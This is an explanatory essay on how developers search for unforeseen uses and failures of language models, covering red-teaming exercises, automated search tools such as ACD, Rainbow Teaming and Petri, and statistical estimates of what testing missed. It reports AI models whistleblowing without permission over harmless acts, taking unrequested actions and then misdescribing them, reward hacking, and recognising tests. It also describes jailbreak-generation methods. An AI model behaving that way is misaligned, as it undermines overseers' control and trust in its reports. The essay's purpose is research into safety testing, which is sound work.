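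OLMo's documentation made such broad claims that it seemed to endorse using the model for legal advice. When a participant with a background in policy research tried this, the model readily gave advice, some of it wrong or invented, and the organisers changed the documentation to exclude that use. Lawyers had already submitted court papers containing cases that other chatbots had made up. Hundreds of people had been free to explore the model, but most had not looked for problems like this one.

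Adding testers helps much less if they all think alike. Suppose each tester has a 10% chance of thinking of a particular use. If 20 testers come up with ideas independently, the chance that at least one thinks of it is 88%. If their backgrounds are so similar that they all have the same ideas, the chance stays at 10%. Real teams fall in between. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teaming at companies and universities, found that test strategies often come from within the red team alone or from a few selected experts.

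Testers also have little time. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, participants had between 30 minutes and two weeks. Kettle had spent four years studying the kind of attack that he asked models to extend. A tester with only an afternoon may notice an odd result but have no time to investigate it.

Secrecy limits who can take part and what later testers can learn. Developers want to protect unreleased products, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that a newly discovered way past a model's safeguards could help attackers if it became public. They add that early access can give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

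In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days testing AI systems in an exercise run by NIST and the non-profit Humane Intelligence. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that they found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, but that the results stayed unpublished, reportedly for political reasons. One participant's post, *unofficial publication* (2025), confirms that the group's report never came out. Other testers therefore couldn't check or build on the findings. Wittmann and colleagues also worked in secret, but they used the time to fix the problem and then published their results.

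Testers must also be able to recognise a dangerous answer. Ahmad and colleagues expect this to require more expertise as models improve. A novice might dismiss a correct and dangerous answer about chemistry as nonsense.

### Do outsiders, experts or bounties find more?

In the two public exercises, the 40 researchers at the NIST event found 139 problems, or about 3.5 each, while the 495 participants at DEF CON submitted 200 reports, or 0.4 each. This difference doesn't show that specialists are nine times as productive, because the two groups tested different systems under different rules, and the DEF CON organisers sent most of the reports back at the first stage of review.

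Individual examples show what outsiders can add. Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude agent in charge of a small shop. According to a longer essay by Kapoor and colleagues, an improved version made a profit each week, but staff at the *Wall Street Journal* still talked it into giving all its products away. NIST expects public competitions to help evaluators study the attacks that dedicated opponents can find, especially against models that resist well-known ones. The shop example and NIST's expectation both support using outsiders to find new attacks, but they are weaker evidence that outsiders find more new uses.

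Some searches require domain experts. People needed to know protein engineering to ask whether design software could disguise a toxin and to judge which variants were plausible. But expertise can also narrow a search, as it seems to have done for many of the hackers at DEF CON. The policy researcher there found something different, partly because of an interest in the promises made in the model's documentation.

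Bounties encourage people to keep trying, but they also determine what people look for. The DEF CON organisers paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available. At first they rejected reports that showed only a single bad answer, which frustrated some participants, so they introduced a $50 reward for interesting examples and kept $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. They received so many routine attacks on the safeguards that they stopped paying $50 for them after the first day. One security engineer complained about both decisions but persisted, learned to produce stronger evidence and earned $2,350, almost a third of the money paid. A developer that wants to hear about new uses would probably need to offer a separate reward for them.

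The case for a mixed team therefore rests mostly on logic and examples. A fair experiment would give hackers, domain experts and ordinary users the same model, tools and number of hours. Judges who didn't know which group had submitted each report would then count the distinct uses that turned out to be real.

### Is red teaming too unsystematic?

Critics object that red teaming produces anecdotes. Two teams testing the same model may find different problems, and a shocking answer may be one the model would give only once in 10,000 attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have questioned whether the method gives reliable and reproducible results.

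This is a good reason not to treat a red team's report as a measurement of how dangerous a model is. But exploration can still be useful, because it supplies hypotheses that controlled tests can check. Red-teamers noticed that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as a string of ordinary characters. OpenAI then evaluated whether the model could disguise a message so that another model could recover it. Wittmann and colleagues likewise began with one person's question, then tested thousands of variants before and after the repair.

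The DEF CON organisers built this distinction into their rewards. A participant could earn $50 for a single suspicious answer but had to show a more general failure to earn $500. Their software also recorded every prompt and response, so nobody could support a claim by showing only the failures.

A new use can go through the same process. A red-teamer might report that someone with a browser and a few personal photographs can use a model to find out where a stranger lives. This is a hypothesis about a particular kind of user, set of tools and goal, and researchers can test it in an uplift trial. The trial might show that people do just as well with the same tools and no model.

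The reply is much less convincing when a red team finds nothing, because controlled tests can rule out false alarms but can't check a use that nobody suggested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, especially if the testers had limited access or resources.

The problems that red teams find become less useful as tests over time. According to *Organization Matters*, defenders who know the categories of attack in advance often strengthen the system against them, and red teams then achieve less with those attacks. Automated tests can keep checking for the old problems. Ahmad and colleagues hope that automation will leave people more time for the areas where their judgement is most valuable.

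## Automated search for capabilities nobody listed

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a method, ACD, for automating the search for new problems. One language model, the "scientist", keeps inventing tasks, and another, the "subject", attempts them. The same model can fill both roles. The method is meant to find abilities and failures that benchmark writers don't think to include.

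### One round, step by step

ACD keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating "Hello, world!". Suppose the archive has grown a little and the scientist is about to invent a geography task.

1. The scientist receives the full code of one task that the subject has passed, say naming a country's capital, and short summaries of other tasks from the archive.
2. It proposes a new "task family", which is to work out from a written description of a street which country the street is in. It writes this as a short program with two examples, instructions for the subject, and a rule that scores each answer 0 or 1. In one example, cars drive on the left, the rear number plates are yellow and the signs give distances in miles (the United Kingdom). In the other, cars also drive on the left, but the stop signs are red triangles that point down (Japan).
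3. ACD tries the task on the subject and shows the scientist the result. The scientist has up to five rounds to fix errors, adjust the difficulty and remove accidental hints. Its first draft mentioned a London bus, so it takes that out.
4. ACD converts the task's description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and finds the five nearest tasks in the archive. GPT-4o compares them with the new task and decides whether it is "interestingly new". The nearest tasks here ask for capitals and flags, which only takes memory, so the new one passes.
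5. The subject attempts the task five times. A success rate of at least 60% counts as a discovered capability, and consistent failure counts as a failure mode. Either way, the task joins the archive and may prompt the next idea.

When a task has no single right answer, such as writing a story, the scoring rule can use GPT-4o as a judge. None of the five steps involves checking who would want the answer, so ACD would record this task as a geography quiz, even though the same skill could help a stalker.

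### What ACD found in GPT-4o

Lu and colleagues ran ACD for 5,000 rounds, with GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have long since surpassed, as both scientist and subject. The run produced 1,330 tasks that passed the novelty filter, and these fell into 25 clusters. Survey participants judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The run cost $450. Lu and colleagues report a cost of about $0.10 per task, but that is the cost per round, and each task ACD kept cost about $0.34. Both figures are far below the cost of a specialist's time.

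According to the automated scoring, GPT-4o passed about 89% of the tasks it had generated. It did worst on advanced mathematics (55%) and passed every task in the clusters for recipes, metaphors, legal drafting and emotional dialogue. It also failed some surprisingly basic tasks. Asked to start from 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, it answered 10 instead of 12.

The search found different tasks when a different model acted as the scientist. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet inventing tasks for GPT-4o, ACD kept 2,873 tasks in 46 clusters, which were more abstract and mixed more disciplines than those from the original run. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several scientist models. About a fifth of proposals were still passing the filter at the end of the original run, so the search had not run out of tasks new enough to pass it.

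These results all come from models released in 2024, so they do not show what the search would find with a current model as scientist or subject.

### New uses or familiar exercises?

Most of the 1,330 tasks look like new examples of familiar kinds of exercise. The clusters include logic puzzles, code, poetry, jokes, recipes, proofs and contracts. No cluster name refers to a harmful use, such as fraud or finding a person. Drafting a contract is a real use of a model, but lawyers could think of it without an automated search.

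The search also didn't identify which of its finds were surprising. Lu and colleagues asked survey participants to do this, but the participants marked around 37% of the tasks as surprising, which was too many to be useful. The researchers then asked the model to predict what people would find surprising, but its choices often differed from the researchers' own, and they eventually picked the examples by hand.

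Some of those examples are weaker than they look. The paper describes GPT-4o solving a new variant of Einstein's riddle, a logic puzzle about five houses, with 17 clues that the researchers could not find online. But the version in the appendix has the 15 clues of the classic "zebra puzzle" from 1962, which GPT-4o had almost certainly seen in training. In another success, GPT-4o described a solid object from three drawings. Taken literally, the front view makes the object 7 units tall and the side view makes it 5, so no such object exists. GPT-4o described a pyramid that was 3 units high but 5 units high in total, and this was accepted as good spatial reasoning.

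ACD's design partly explains why it stays close to ordinary exercises. Every task is text, the subject replies once, and the researchers told ACD not to use the internet or the file system, so it could not have discovered that o3 can be used to locate people from photographs. The researchers also told the scientist not to combine too many concepts in one task. This makes scoring cleaner but discourages tasks that combine harmless abilities, the risk described in Spera's proof.

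ACD also varies the task much more than how it uses the model. It has the subject model reason step by step before answering because people had already discovered that this helps. A search that asked GPT-3 only for final answers would have missed its arithmetic ability.

Another difficulty is deciding what counts as new. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the scientist, nine of the 46 clusters had "quantum" in their names, including quantum-inspired music and quantum-inspired storytelling. The descriptions of these tasks differ enough to pass the filter, but many of the tasks probably require much the same ability to write plausibly about an invented concept.

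Two later papers suggest better ways to group what a search finds. *ProbeLLM* (2026) groups a model's failures by topic and by how the model fails, and uses similar questions that the model answered correctly to mark the limits of each weakness. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) treats two incidents as the same failure mode if a single concrete safeguard would detect or prevent both. Under that rule, two ways of locating a stranger would count separately if they needed different safeguards. New riddles would not add to a list of dangers, however many the search produced.

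### Searches that begin with a human list

Other automated searches find more harmful behavior because people direct them to look for it. An early example is *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), which searches for prompts that make a model give unsafe answers. It uses quality-diversity search, which looks for the best solution of each kind instead of a single best solution.

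The researchers laid out a grid of ten risk categories, such as "Criminal Planning", by ten attack styles, such as "Role Play". For each cell *z*, the search looks for a prompt *x* that belongs there, written *d*(*x*) = *z*, and that maximizes *f*(*x*), its success at provoking an unsafe answer. In each round, one model rewrites a stored prompt to fit a different cell. For example, a role-play about planning a crime might become a misspelled request for help with a scam. The target model answers the new prompt, and a judge compares this answer with the answer to that cell's current prompt. The search then stores whichever prompt led to the less safe answer in the cell.

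After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 stored prompts worked against two small Llama models, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The search did worse when it ignored earlier prompts, so success in one category helped it in others. But it could only fill the 100 cells that people had defined. If they had left surveillance out of the ten risk categories, running more rounds would not have added it.

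ACE, which Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) present in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, borrows ACD's scientist and subject but starts from a field chosen by a person. In their experiment, o4-mini divided mathematics into 10 areas and 78 capabilities and wrote 8,529 tasks. ACE maps the capabilities by the meaning of their descriptions, tests a few, and predicts the scores of the rest. One version then tests whichever capability has the most uncertain prediction. Testing only some capabilities saves money, but the method assumes that neighbouring capabilities have similar scores, so it works least well for an isolated ability that could not be predicted from its neighbours.

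Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, tests models for troubling behaviour in long, simulated situations. A researcher writes "seed instructions" that describe what to investigate. An auditor model then plays the user, invents tools and their results, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model scores the transcripts so that people can read the most worrying ones. In Petri's first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models.

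Anthropic had already seen models whistleblow, meaning they reported apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, but Petri made it easier to vary the circumstances. Some models tried to report a company for putting sugar in sweets or dumping clean water in the sea, even though the scenario made clear that these acts were harmless.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds and tested newer models. People who read the transcripts noticed that Grok 4 repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and misdescribed them when questioned. This suggests that Petri can reveal patterns beyond those its seeds describe. However, the seeds still come from people. Anthropic reports spending most of its seed-writing time brainstorming possible behaviours and scenarios, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues.

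A model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. Anthropic edited the seeds and added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. These changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47%, but also made some opportunities for misconduct so inconspicuous that models missed them. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how hard it was to tell Petri's audits from real use. The audits' "realism win rate" was only 4.6% for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the scoring without doing the task as intended. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code raised the rate to 32.8%, but did not significantly change how often models cheated.

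Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures a behaviour that researchers have already identified. A person describes the behaviour, such as a model encouraging a user's delusions. One agent interprets the description, another writes scenarios that might provoke the behaviour, a third acts them out with the target, and a judge scores the results. The Bloom team recommends discovering a behaviour with Petri and then using Bloom to measure how common it is.

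Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools, and the third version includes Bloom. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* still takes seed instructions from users, although it comes with more than 170.

| Method | What people specify | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| ACD | The task format, the scoring options and general instructions to the scientist | Uses that need images, real tools, a long exchange or a particular user |
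| ACE | The field, such as mathematics | Everything outside the field, and isolated abilities within it |
| Rainbow Teaming | Risk categories and attack styles | Harms and styles that have no place on the grid |
| Petri | Seed instructions and what the judge scores | Behaviour that no seed leads to, or that neither the scores nor a reader picks up |
| Bloom | One behaviour | Most other behaviours |

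ACD and ACE test what a model can do, Rainbow Teaming tests whether its safeguards hold, and Petri and Bloom mostly test how it tends to behave. None of these methods is designed to list what different people could do with a model and the tools they have.

### When the judge is wrong

All these searches produce too many results for people to check by hand, so they rely on automated judges. Lu and colleagues compared ACD's scoring with human judgements using F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Precision *P* is the share of answers the automated scoring passed that people also passed. Recall *R* is the share of answers people passed that the scoring also passed. Then

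F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

and a perfect judge would get 1. ACD's scoring got 0.86, and its errors more often let a wrong answer through than rejected a right one.

F1 can make a judge look better than it is when most answers are correct. If people passed 90% of the answers, a judge that passed everything would have a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.95. Lu and colleagues describe their F1 graphs as class-balanced, which should reduce this problem.

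The automated judge and the human raters agreed less on tasks that the humans rated "Very Difficult". As tasks got harder, the success rate the humans reported fell steeply, while the judge's rate hardly changed. The judge may have accepted impressive but wrong answers. The humans may also have been mistaken, since they were not specialists and had at most two minutes per task. Neither the judge nor the humans are a reliable standard on the hardest tasks, and a dangerous new ability in a technical field would probably appear in tasks like these.

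Even the examples that Lu and colleagues selected contain doubtful verdicts. In one supposed failure, GPT-4o had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" unchanged. A simple program following the steps in order would do the same, because no lower-case "dog" remains by the last step. In another, GPT-4o had to build a cipher from the names of colours but used ten animals instead. The cipher is otherwise correct, so it was probably the response to the other task in the same family, printed in the wrong place.

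The automated scoring also rejected some correct answers, including the solutions to a quadratic equation, apparently because of how it parsed the response. In a search for dangerous capabilities, such errors are worse than false successes because they hide an ability the search has found.

Disagreement among people limits how closely an automated judge can match them. In the Rainbow Teaming study, two people agreed on whether an answer was unsafe 83% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with people 81% of the time. On 40 transcripts that Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues scored by hand for Bloom, Claude Opus 4.1's rankings had a correlation of 0.86 with theirs. The team had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying that model's mistakes, which probably improved its result. They also warn that Bloom is less suitable for checking whether code works or a complex proof is right, which a search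 for technical capabilities has to do.

### Can a model think of what its testers would miss?

In ACD's main experiment, GPT-4o invented the tasks, decided which were new, attempted them and judged the open-ended answers, so a gap in its knowledge could affect every stage. It might fail to propose a use, dismiss one as nothing new, or fail to recognise a successful attempt. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist, the model that invents the tasks, changed only the first stage, because GPT-4o still ran the novelty filter.

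Lu and colleagues repeated the search three times from different random starting points, for 500 rounds each, and found broadly the same range of tasks. They take this as a sign that ACD gives a stable picture of a model's capabilities. It also suggests that rerunning the same scientist is unlikely to find much of what it missed the first time.

Bloom provides more direct evidence that the choice of searcher matters, because its developers planted the behaviour they were looking for. They instructed a model to become increasingly cheerful during a conversation, then had several other models try to elicit this behaviour using the same scenarios. When most of these models ran the scenarios, the altered model scored about 6 points higher than the normal one on a ten-point scale. When GPT-5 ran them, the gap was only 1 point. Someone using only GPT-5 might have concluded that there was little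 to find.

Using models from different companies should help, but they may have learned from much of the same text and share some of the same gaps. In *Discovery Foundation Models*, Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) argue that a search cannot recover a property that its evaluator systematically ignores, and that "a fixed representation cannot express a variable it omits". They have an interest in the argument because they are promoting a system meant to revise both the evaluator and the representation, but it applies well to ACD. ACD's task format has no field for the user's purpose, so a longer run would still leave that purpose out.

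Current models should have more original ideas than GPT-4o did. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) scored scientific ideas from 28 models and found that more capable models tended to be more original. Access to tools improved the total scores of 19 models, but mainly by making their ideas better grounded. A scientist model with a browser might therefore propose better-supported uses, but not more unusual ones.

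Models can also beat experts' suggestions when they have a way to measure progress. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on AI agents that worked as alignment researchers to reduce ten failures in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. However, people had already named the failures, and Anthropic cautions that evaluations like Petri are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

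Kettle's search for web attacks is better evidence that a model can find something its tester would have missed, because its most productive idea came from a line he would have passed over. Unlike ACD, his system had a large supply of outside documents to draw ideas from and real websites on which to test attacks. A search for other harmful uses could similarly draw on police reports, product manuals or user complaints. Testing the results would be harder, because testers can't try out a fraud on real victims.

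Another approach relies less on evaluators' imagination. *ACaM* (2026) analyses the code of an AI agent's tools, separately and in combination, to find what the agent could do with them. It can flag dangerous capabilities that none of the tools' descriptions mention. This would help with a tool that does more than its name suggests, but code analysis cannot show that a model can recognise streets from photographs, because that ability is in the model's weights.

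Researchers could also test automated search on a past case. They could use a scientist model whose training data ended before o3's release, so that, unlike a human forecaster, it could not have heard what happened after the release. They could describe o3's features to the model, ask it to list possible uses with the user, tools and goal for each, and check whether the list included finding a stranger from a holiday photograph.

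## Estimating how much the search has missed

Testing an automated search on a past case, such as o3 and the holiday photographs, would show whether it can find a use that people already know about. A developer about to release a model also wants to know how much the search has missed among uses that nobody knows about yet. Statistics can help estimate this from the kinds of use that the search found only once.

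### Kinds seen only once

Suppose evaluators sample conversations at random, collect 1,000 harmful uses of a model and sort them into kinds. Some kinds, such as scam emails, turn up hundreds of times, while 60 kinds turn up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea attributed to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next find will be of a new kind:

kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of finds = 60 ÷ 1,000 = 6%

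To see why this works, suppose we remove one of the 1,000 finds at random. Its kind will be missing from the other 999 only if it was the sole find of that kind, which is true of 60 finds. The removed find therefore has a 6% chance of being new to a search of 999 finds, and the next find should have about the same chance of being new to the full 1,000.

The 6% is a share of future finds, and it doesn't show how many kinds are missing. It could reflect 60 unseen kinds that each make up one find in 1,000, or 60,000 that each make up one in a million. The share of conversations that contain a new kind depends on how common harmful use is. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a harmful use, a new kind will turn up in about one in 17,000.

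The estimate is also uncertain. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* warns that a rule based on it alone may stop a search too early, because it varies a lot in small samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any population. If *M* is the true chance of something new, *G* the estimate and *N* the number of finds, then with 95% confidence

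|*M* − *G*| ≤ 1/*N* + 2.42 √(ln 80 / *N*)

For 1,000 finds, the right-hand side is 16 percentage points, so the true chance could be as high as 22%. Getting within one point would take about 257,000 finds. These figures are pessimistic for most populations because the guarantee covers the worst case.

### When a test finds nothing

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of a single kind of event that hasn't happened in *n* independent trials. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without the event, the bound is about 1%.

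An upper bound of 1% on the event's rate would reassure a surgeon who performs 50 operations a year, but a model used a million times a day could produce the event up to 10,000 times a day and still be within that bound. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million trials in which the event never occurs.

The rule also assumes that testers would notice the event if it happened. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, test a new model by having it write the next reply in old ChatGPT conversations. They also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new type of misaligned behaviour above a certain rate in real traffic.

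To set that rate, they assumed that their automated audit would catch any new type that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new types. With about 700,000 sampled items, the threshold came to 0.00286%, or one in 35,000. Allowing for an imperfect audit and several unknown types made this bound nearly seven times weaker than the one in 230,000 given by the rule of three. The audit found no new type, but there is limited evidence that it would have caught one, mainly its detection of a single, fairly common behaviour in an earlier model.

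### From insects to software to language models

Ecologists use such estimates to judge how many species a survey has missed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied them to fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to try to make it fail. Each input corresponds to a captured insect, and the path it takes through the program's code might count as its species.

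Before Böhme's approach, a security researcher whose fuzzer had run for a week without finding a bug had little to report. Now they can estimate an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes a bug. If every bug would count as a new species, that chance can't be higher than the chance that the input belongs to a new species. Suppose a fuzzer has tried ten million inputs and seen 50 paths exactly once. The chance that the next input takes a new path is then about five in a million, so the chance that it exposes a bug is at most about that. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) states the same result.

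Böhme tested the estimates by fuzzing six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the campaigns went on, even though the fuzzer's new inputs depended partly on earlier ones.

Software testers usually want to cover all of a program's possible inputs evenly, whereas an AI developer can weight uses by how often they occur. Weighting by frequency avoids the exponential growth in tests that Burden describes, because a random sample of conversations can estimate the share of unseen uses however many ways there are to combine tasks. But a rare use will appear in the sample only by luck.

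Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied species counting to what language models know. They asked each model 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems, checked the answers against reference works, and merged different names for the same theorem. They then estimated how many more theorems would appear if they kept asking.

If a search has found *n*₁ kinds once, *n*₂ twice and so on, the expected number of new kinds in a further search of the same length is *n*₁ − *n*₂ + *n*₃ − … With 60 kinds seen once, 25 twice and 10 three times, the first three terms give 45. For a further search *t* times as long as the original, each term *n*ₛ is multiplied by *t*ˢ, so when *t* is greater than 1, small errors in the counts soon become large errors in the estimate. Li and colleagues used a smoothed version of this formula that shrinks the later terms.

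Li and colleagues' estimates changed the ranking of some models. GPT-3.5 named 868 different theorems and GPT-4o named 702, but the estimated totals were 1,064 for GPT-3.5 and 1,189 for GPT-4o. The number of theorems named once, twice, three times and so on fell more steeply for GPT-4o than for GPT-3.5, which they take as a sign that GPT-4o had more rare theorems left to name.

Li and colleagues checked the method by hiding between half and three quarters of the answers and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were close, but the hidden part was at most three times the size of the visible part. The totals are much less certain because they are extrapolated to a further search 100 times as long.

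### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer may also know exactly which behaviour to worry about but never see it in a small test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a model's answers vary, so a request that the model refuses nearly every time may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. Measuring that chance for each request gives the tester more information than a list of refusals.

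Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the probability *p* that each request would produce a particular harmful answer, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest *p* among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. To make each forecast, they converted *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), fitted a straight line through the ten highest scores and extended it. Under extreme-value theory, the statistics of extremes such as record floods, the highest scores should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests.

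For example, suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Extending the line gives a chance of about 0.2% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000. Trying each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers.

Overall, the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was about 50-fold, so some of the misses must have been very large.

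This method is useful for deciding whether a known danger will emerge at scale, but it can't reveal a danger that nobody has named, because the tester must specify the harmful answer before measuring its probability. Jones and colleagues also drew their small and large samples from the same source, so they didn't test what happens when users change their requests or attackers adapt to the model.

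### Where the assumptions fail

All these methods assume that the sample comes from the distribution that matters. If a dangerous use occurs in one of every ten million ordinary conversations, a random sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) acknowledges that its method would probably miss a failure this rare. An adversary who knows about the use can repeat it in every conversation, so its rarity among ordinary users gives no protection.

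Statisticians can correct for a mismatch between test questions and real use if they know its size. If testers draw chemistry questions ten times as often as users ask them, each new failure on a chemistry question should count as a tenth of a failure. Nobody has the equivalent figures for attackers, so the same correction can't be made for them.

The estimate also depends on how evaluators define a kind. In the example of 1,000 finds, suppose 40 of the 60 kinds seen once are different ways of locating a stranger. If evaluators merge them into one kind, only 20 kinds seen once remain, and the estimate falls from 6% to 2% although the model hasn't changed. Splitting kinds raises the estimate. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) found that dividing 14 activities in wearable motion-sensor data into 78 more specific states raised the estimated share that the data covered poorly.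 *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that failing to merge paraphrases also makes the estimate too high.

Theorems suit this method because they have names. Li and colleagues doubt that it would work as easily for proof techniques, which are hard to identify and often occur together. Harmful uses are probably more like proof techniques. Counting two uses as the same kind when one safeguard would stop both at least gives developers a definition they can act on.

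The estimate also assumes that the tools stay the same. Suppose 300 novices with a chatbot all fail to complete a cyberattack, so the upper bound on their success rate is 1%. The developer then releases an agent that runs commands itself, like the one that solved RAND's challenges in under an hour each. The 1% bound doesn't apply to novices using the agent, so testing has to start over. A new scaffold built by someone outside the company has the same effect, and the developer may not hear about it. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. They also had to leave out conversations with file attachments, so their sample would probably have missed people using photographs to find strangers.

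Even when every assumption holds, the estimates give a new kind of spam the same weight as a new route to a pandemic. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each state by its risk, but evaluators can't assign a weight to a use they haven't imagined.

### A fifth of the tasks were still new

Near the end of the 5,000-round run of Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), about 20% of the proposed tasks were still passing its novelty filter. It would be a mistake to treat this as a Good–Turing estimate and conclude that the search had covered 80% of what GPT-4o could do.

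A Good–Turing estimate needs independent draws from a fixed population. ACD showed the scientist model a selection of earlier tasks and asked for something different, so each proposal depended on what the search had already found. The filter also removed near-duplicates, the repeats that Good–Turing relies on. The estimated chance that the next task is a new kind is therefore 100% if each of the 1,330 surviving tasks counts as its own kind, since each appears exactly once, but 0% if the 25 clusters are the kinds, since probably none of them contains only one task.

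Böhme's results show that some adaptation doesn't necessarily make an estimate unreliable. But the fuzzer in that work still produced many inputs of the same species, whereas ACD tries to avoid repeats.

The 20% rate suggests that the search stopped at 5,000 rounds because of budget. Over the whole run, 27% of proposals passed the filter, so the rate had fallen only moderately by the end. If it had stayed at 20%, another 1,000 rounds would have added about 200 tasks. But even a rate near zero would not have proved full coverage, because the scientist might have run out of ideas.

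To get a proper estimate, Lu and colleagues could ask the scientist model for tasks thousands of times with the same prompt, without showing it the archive, and count how many kinds of task appear only once. This would estimate how much of what that model could propose had not yet appeared. The full range of its proposals could still be much narrower than what users will think of.

### When to stop

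Developers check their results as they go and stop when the numbers look good. This makes an ordinary 95% bound unreliable, because a lucky run can end the search early. If someone made 20 independent checks, the chance that at least one bound was wrong would be 64%. Real checks share data, so the chance is lower, but still more than 5%.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* solves this with an imaginary bet. Suppose a developer wants to show that fewer than 1% of sessions would contain a new kind of failure. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that this is true. In the simplest version, each session without a new kind of failure multiplies the money by 1.01, and each session with one multiplies it by 0.01. If the true rate is 1% or higher, the odds don't favour the gambler, who has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The developer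 can therefore check the total after every session and stop testing when it reaches $20.

If no new failures appear, this takes 302 sessions, almost the same number as the rule of three gives. A single new kind of failure near the end would set the gambler back by about 460 sessions. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points, so early discoveries set the gambler back less.

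The method can still be slow. Its developers' own test used about 5,000 real coding sessions, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds with the help of a language model. The chance that a session would contain a new kind of failure started at about 15%, and it took about 3,000 sessions on average to certify that the chance had fallen below 10%. If every failure is unique, the chance never falls, so the search can't reach a target below the starting level.

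A developer could build a defensible stopping rule on this method:

1. Before testing, write down which conversations to sample, which tools the model will have, what counts as a harmful use and when two uses are the same kind.
2. Choose a tolerable rate, such as one conversation in 10,000, based on how many people will use the model.
3. Sample at random, and hide some known harmful uses in the sample to see how many the reviewers catch. If they catch only half, the bound on the true rate doubles.
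4. Stop when the betting bound, corrected for missed uses, falls below the tolerable rate. If the money for testing runs out first, publish the bound reached so far.
5. Start again whenever the tools or the users change substantially.
6. Run a separate search that imitates attackers, and don't add its clean results to the count.

If the tolerable rate is one in 10,000 and reviewers miss nothing, the simplest bet would need about 30,000 conversations in a row without a new kind of harmful use. The developer could then claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 conversations like those sampled, with the same tools, would contain a kind not already recorded. At a million such conversations a day, nearly 100 a day could still contain one.

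## Finding new uses after release, and what policies require

Users try far more things with a model in its first week than testers could in a year, so developers can learn a lot by watching real use. Reading every conversation would invade people's privacy and would be impractical, since a million conversations at one minute each would take a full-time reader about eight years.

### How Clio groups conversations

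In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a tool that uses Claude to summarise and group conversations so that staff can see patterns without reading the conversations. For example, staff might see that some users have been asking where photographs were taken.

1. Claude answers a few set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted and in which language. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details. It might write "find out where a street photograph was taken".
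2. Clio converts these short summaries into embeddings and puts similar ones in the same cluster.
3. Claude reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and gives the cluster a title and a description.
4. Clio drops clusters with too few users or conversations, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for anything that might identify someone.
5. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow ones, for staff to browse.

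In a trial on about 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Clio can find uses that nobody named beforehand, which is its main advantage over a filter that looks for listed harms. It helped Anthropic discover a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce search engine spam, although each conversation looked harmless by itself.

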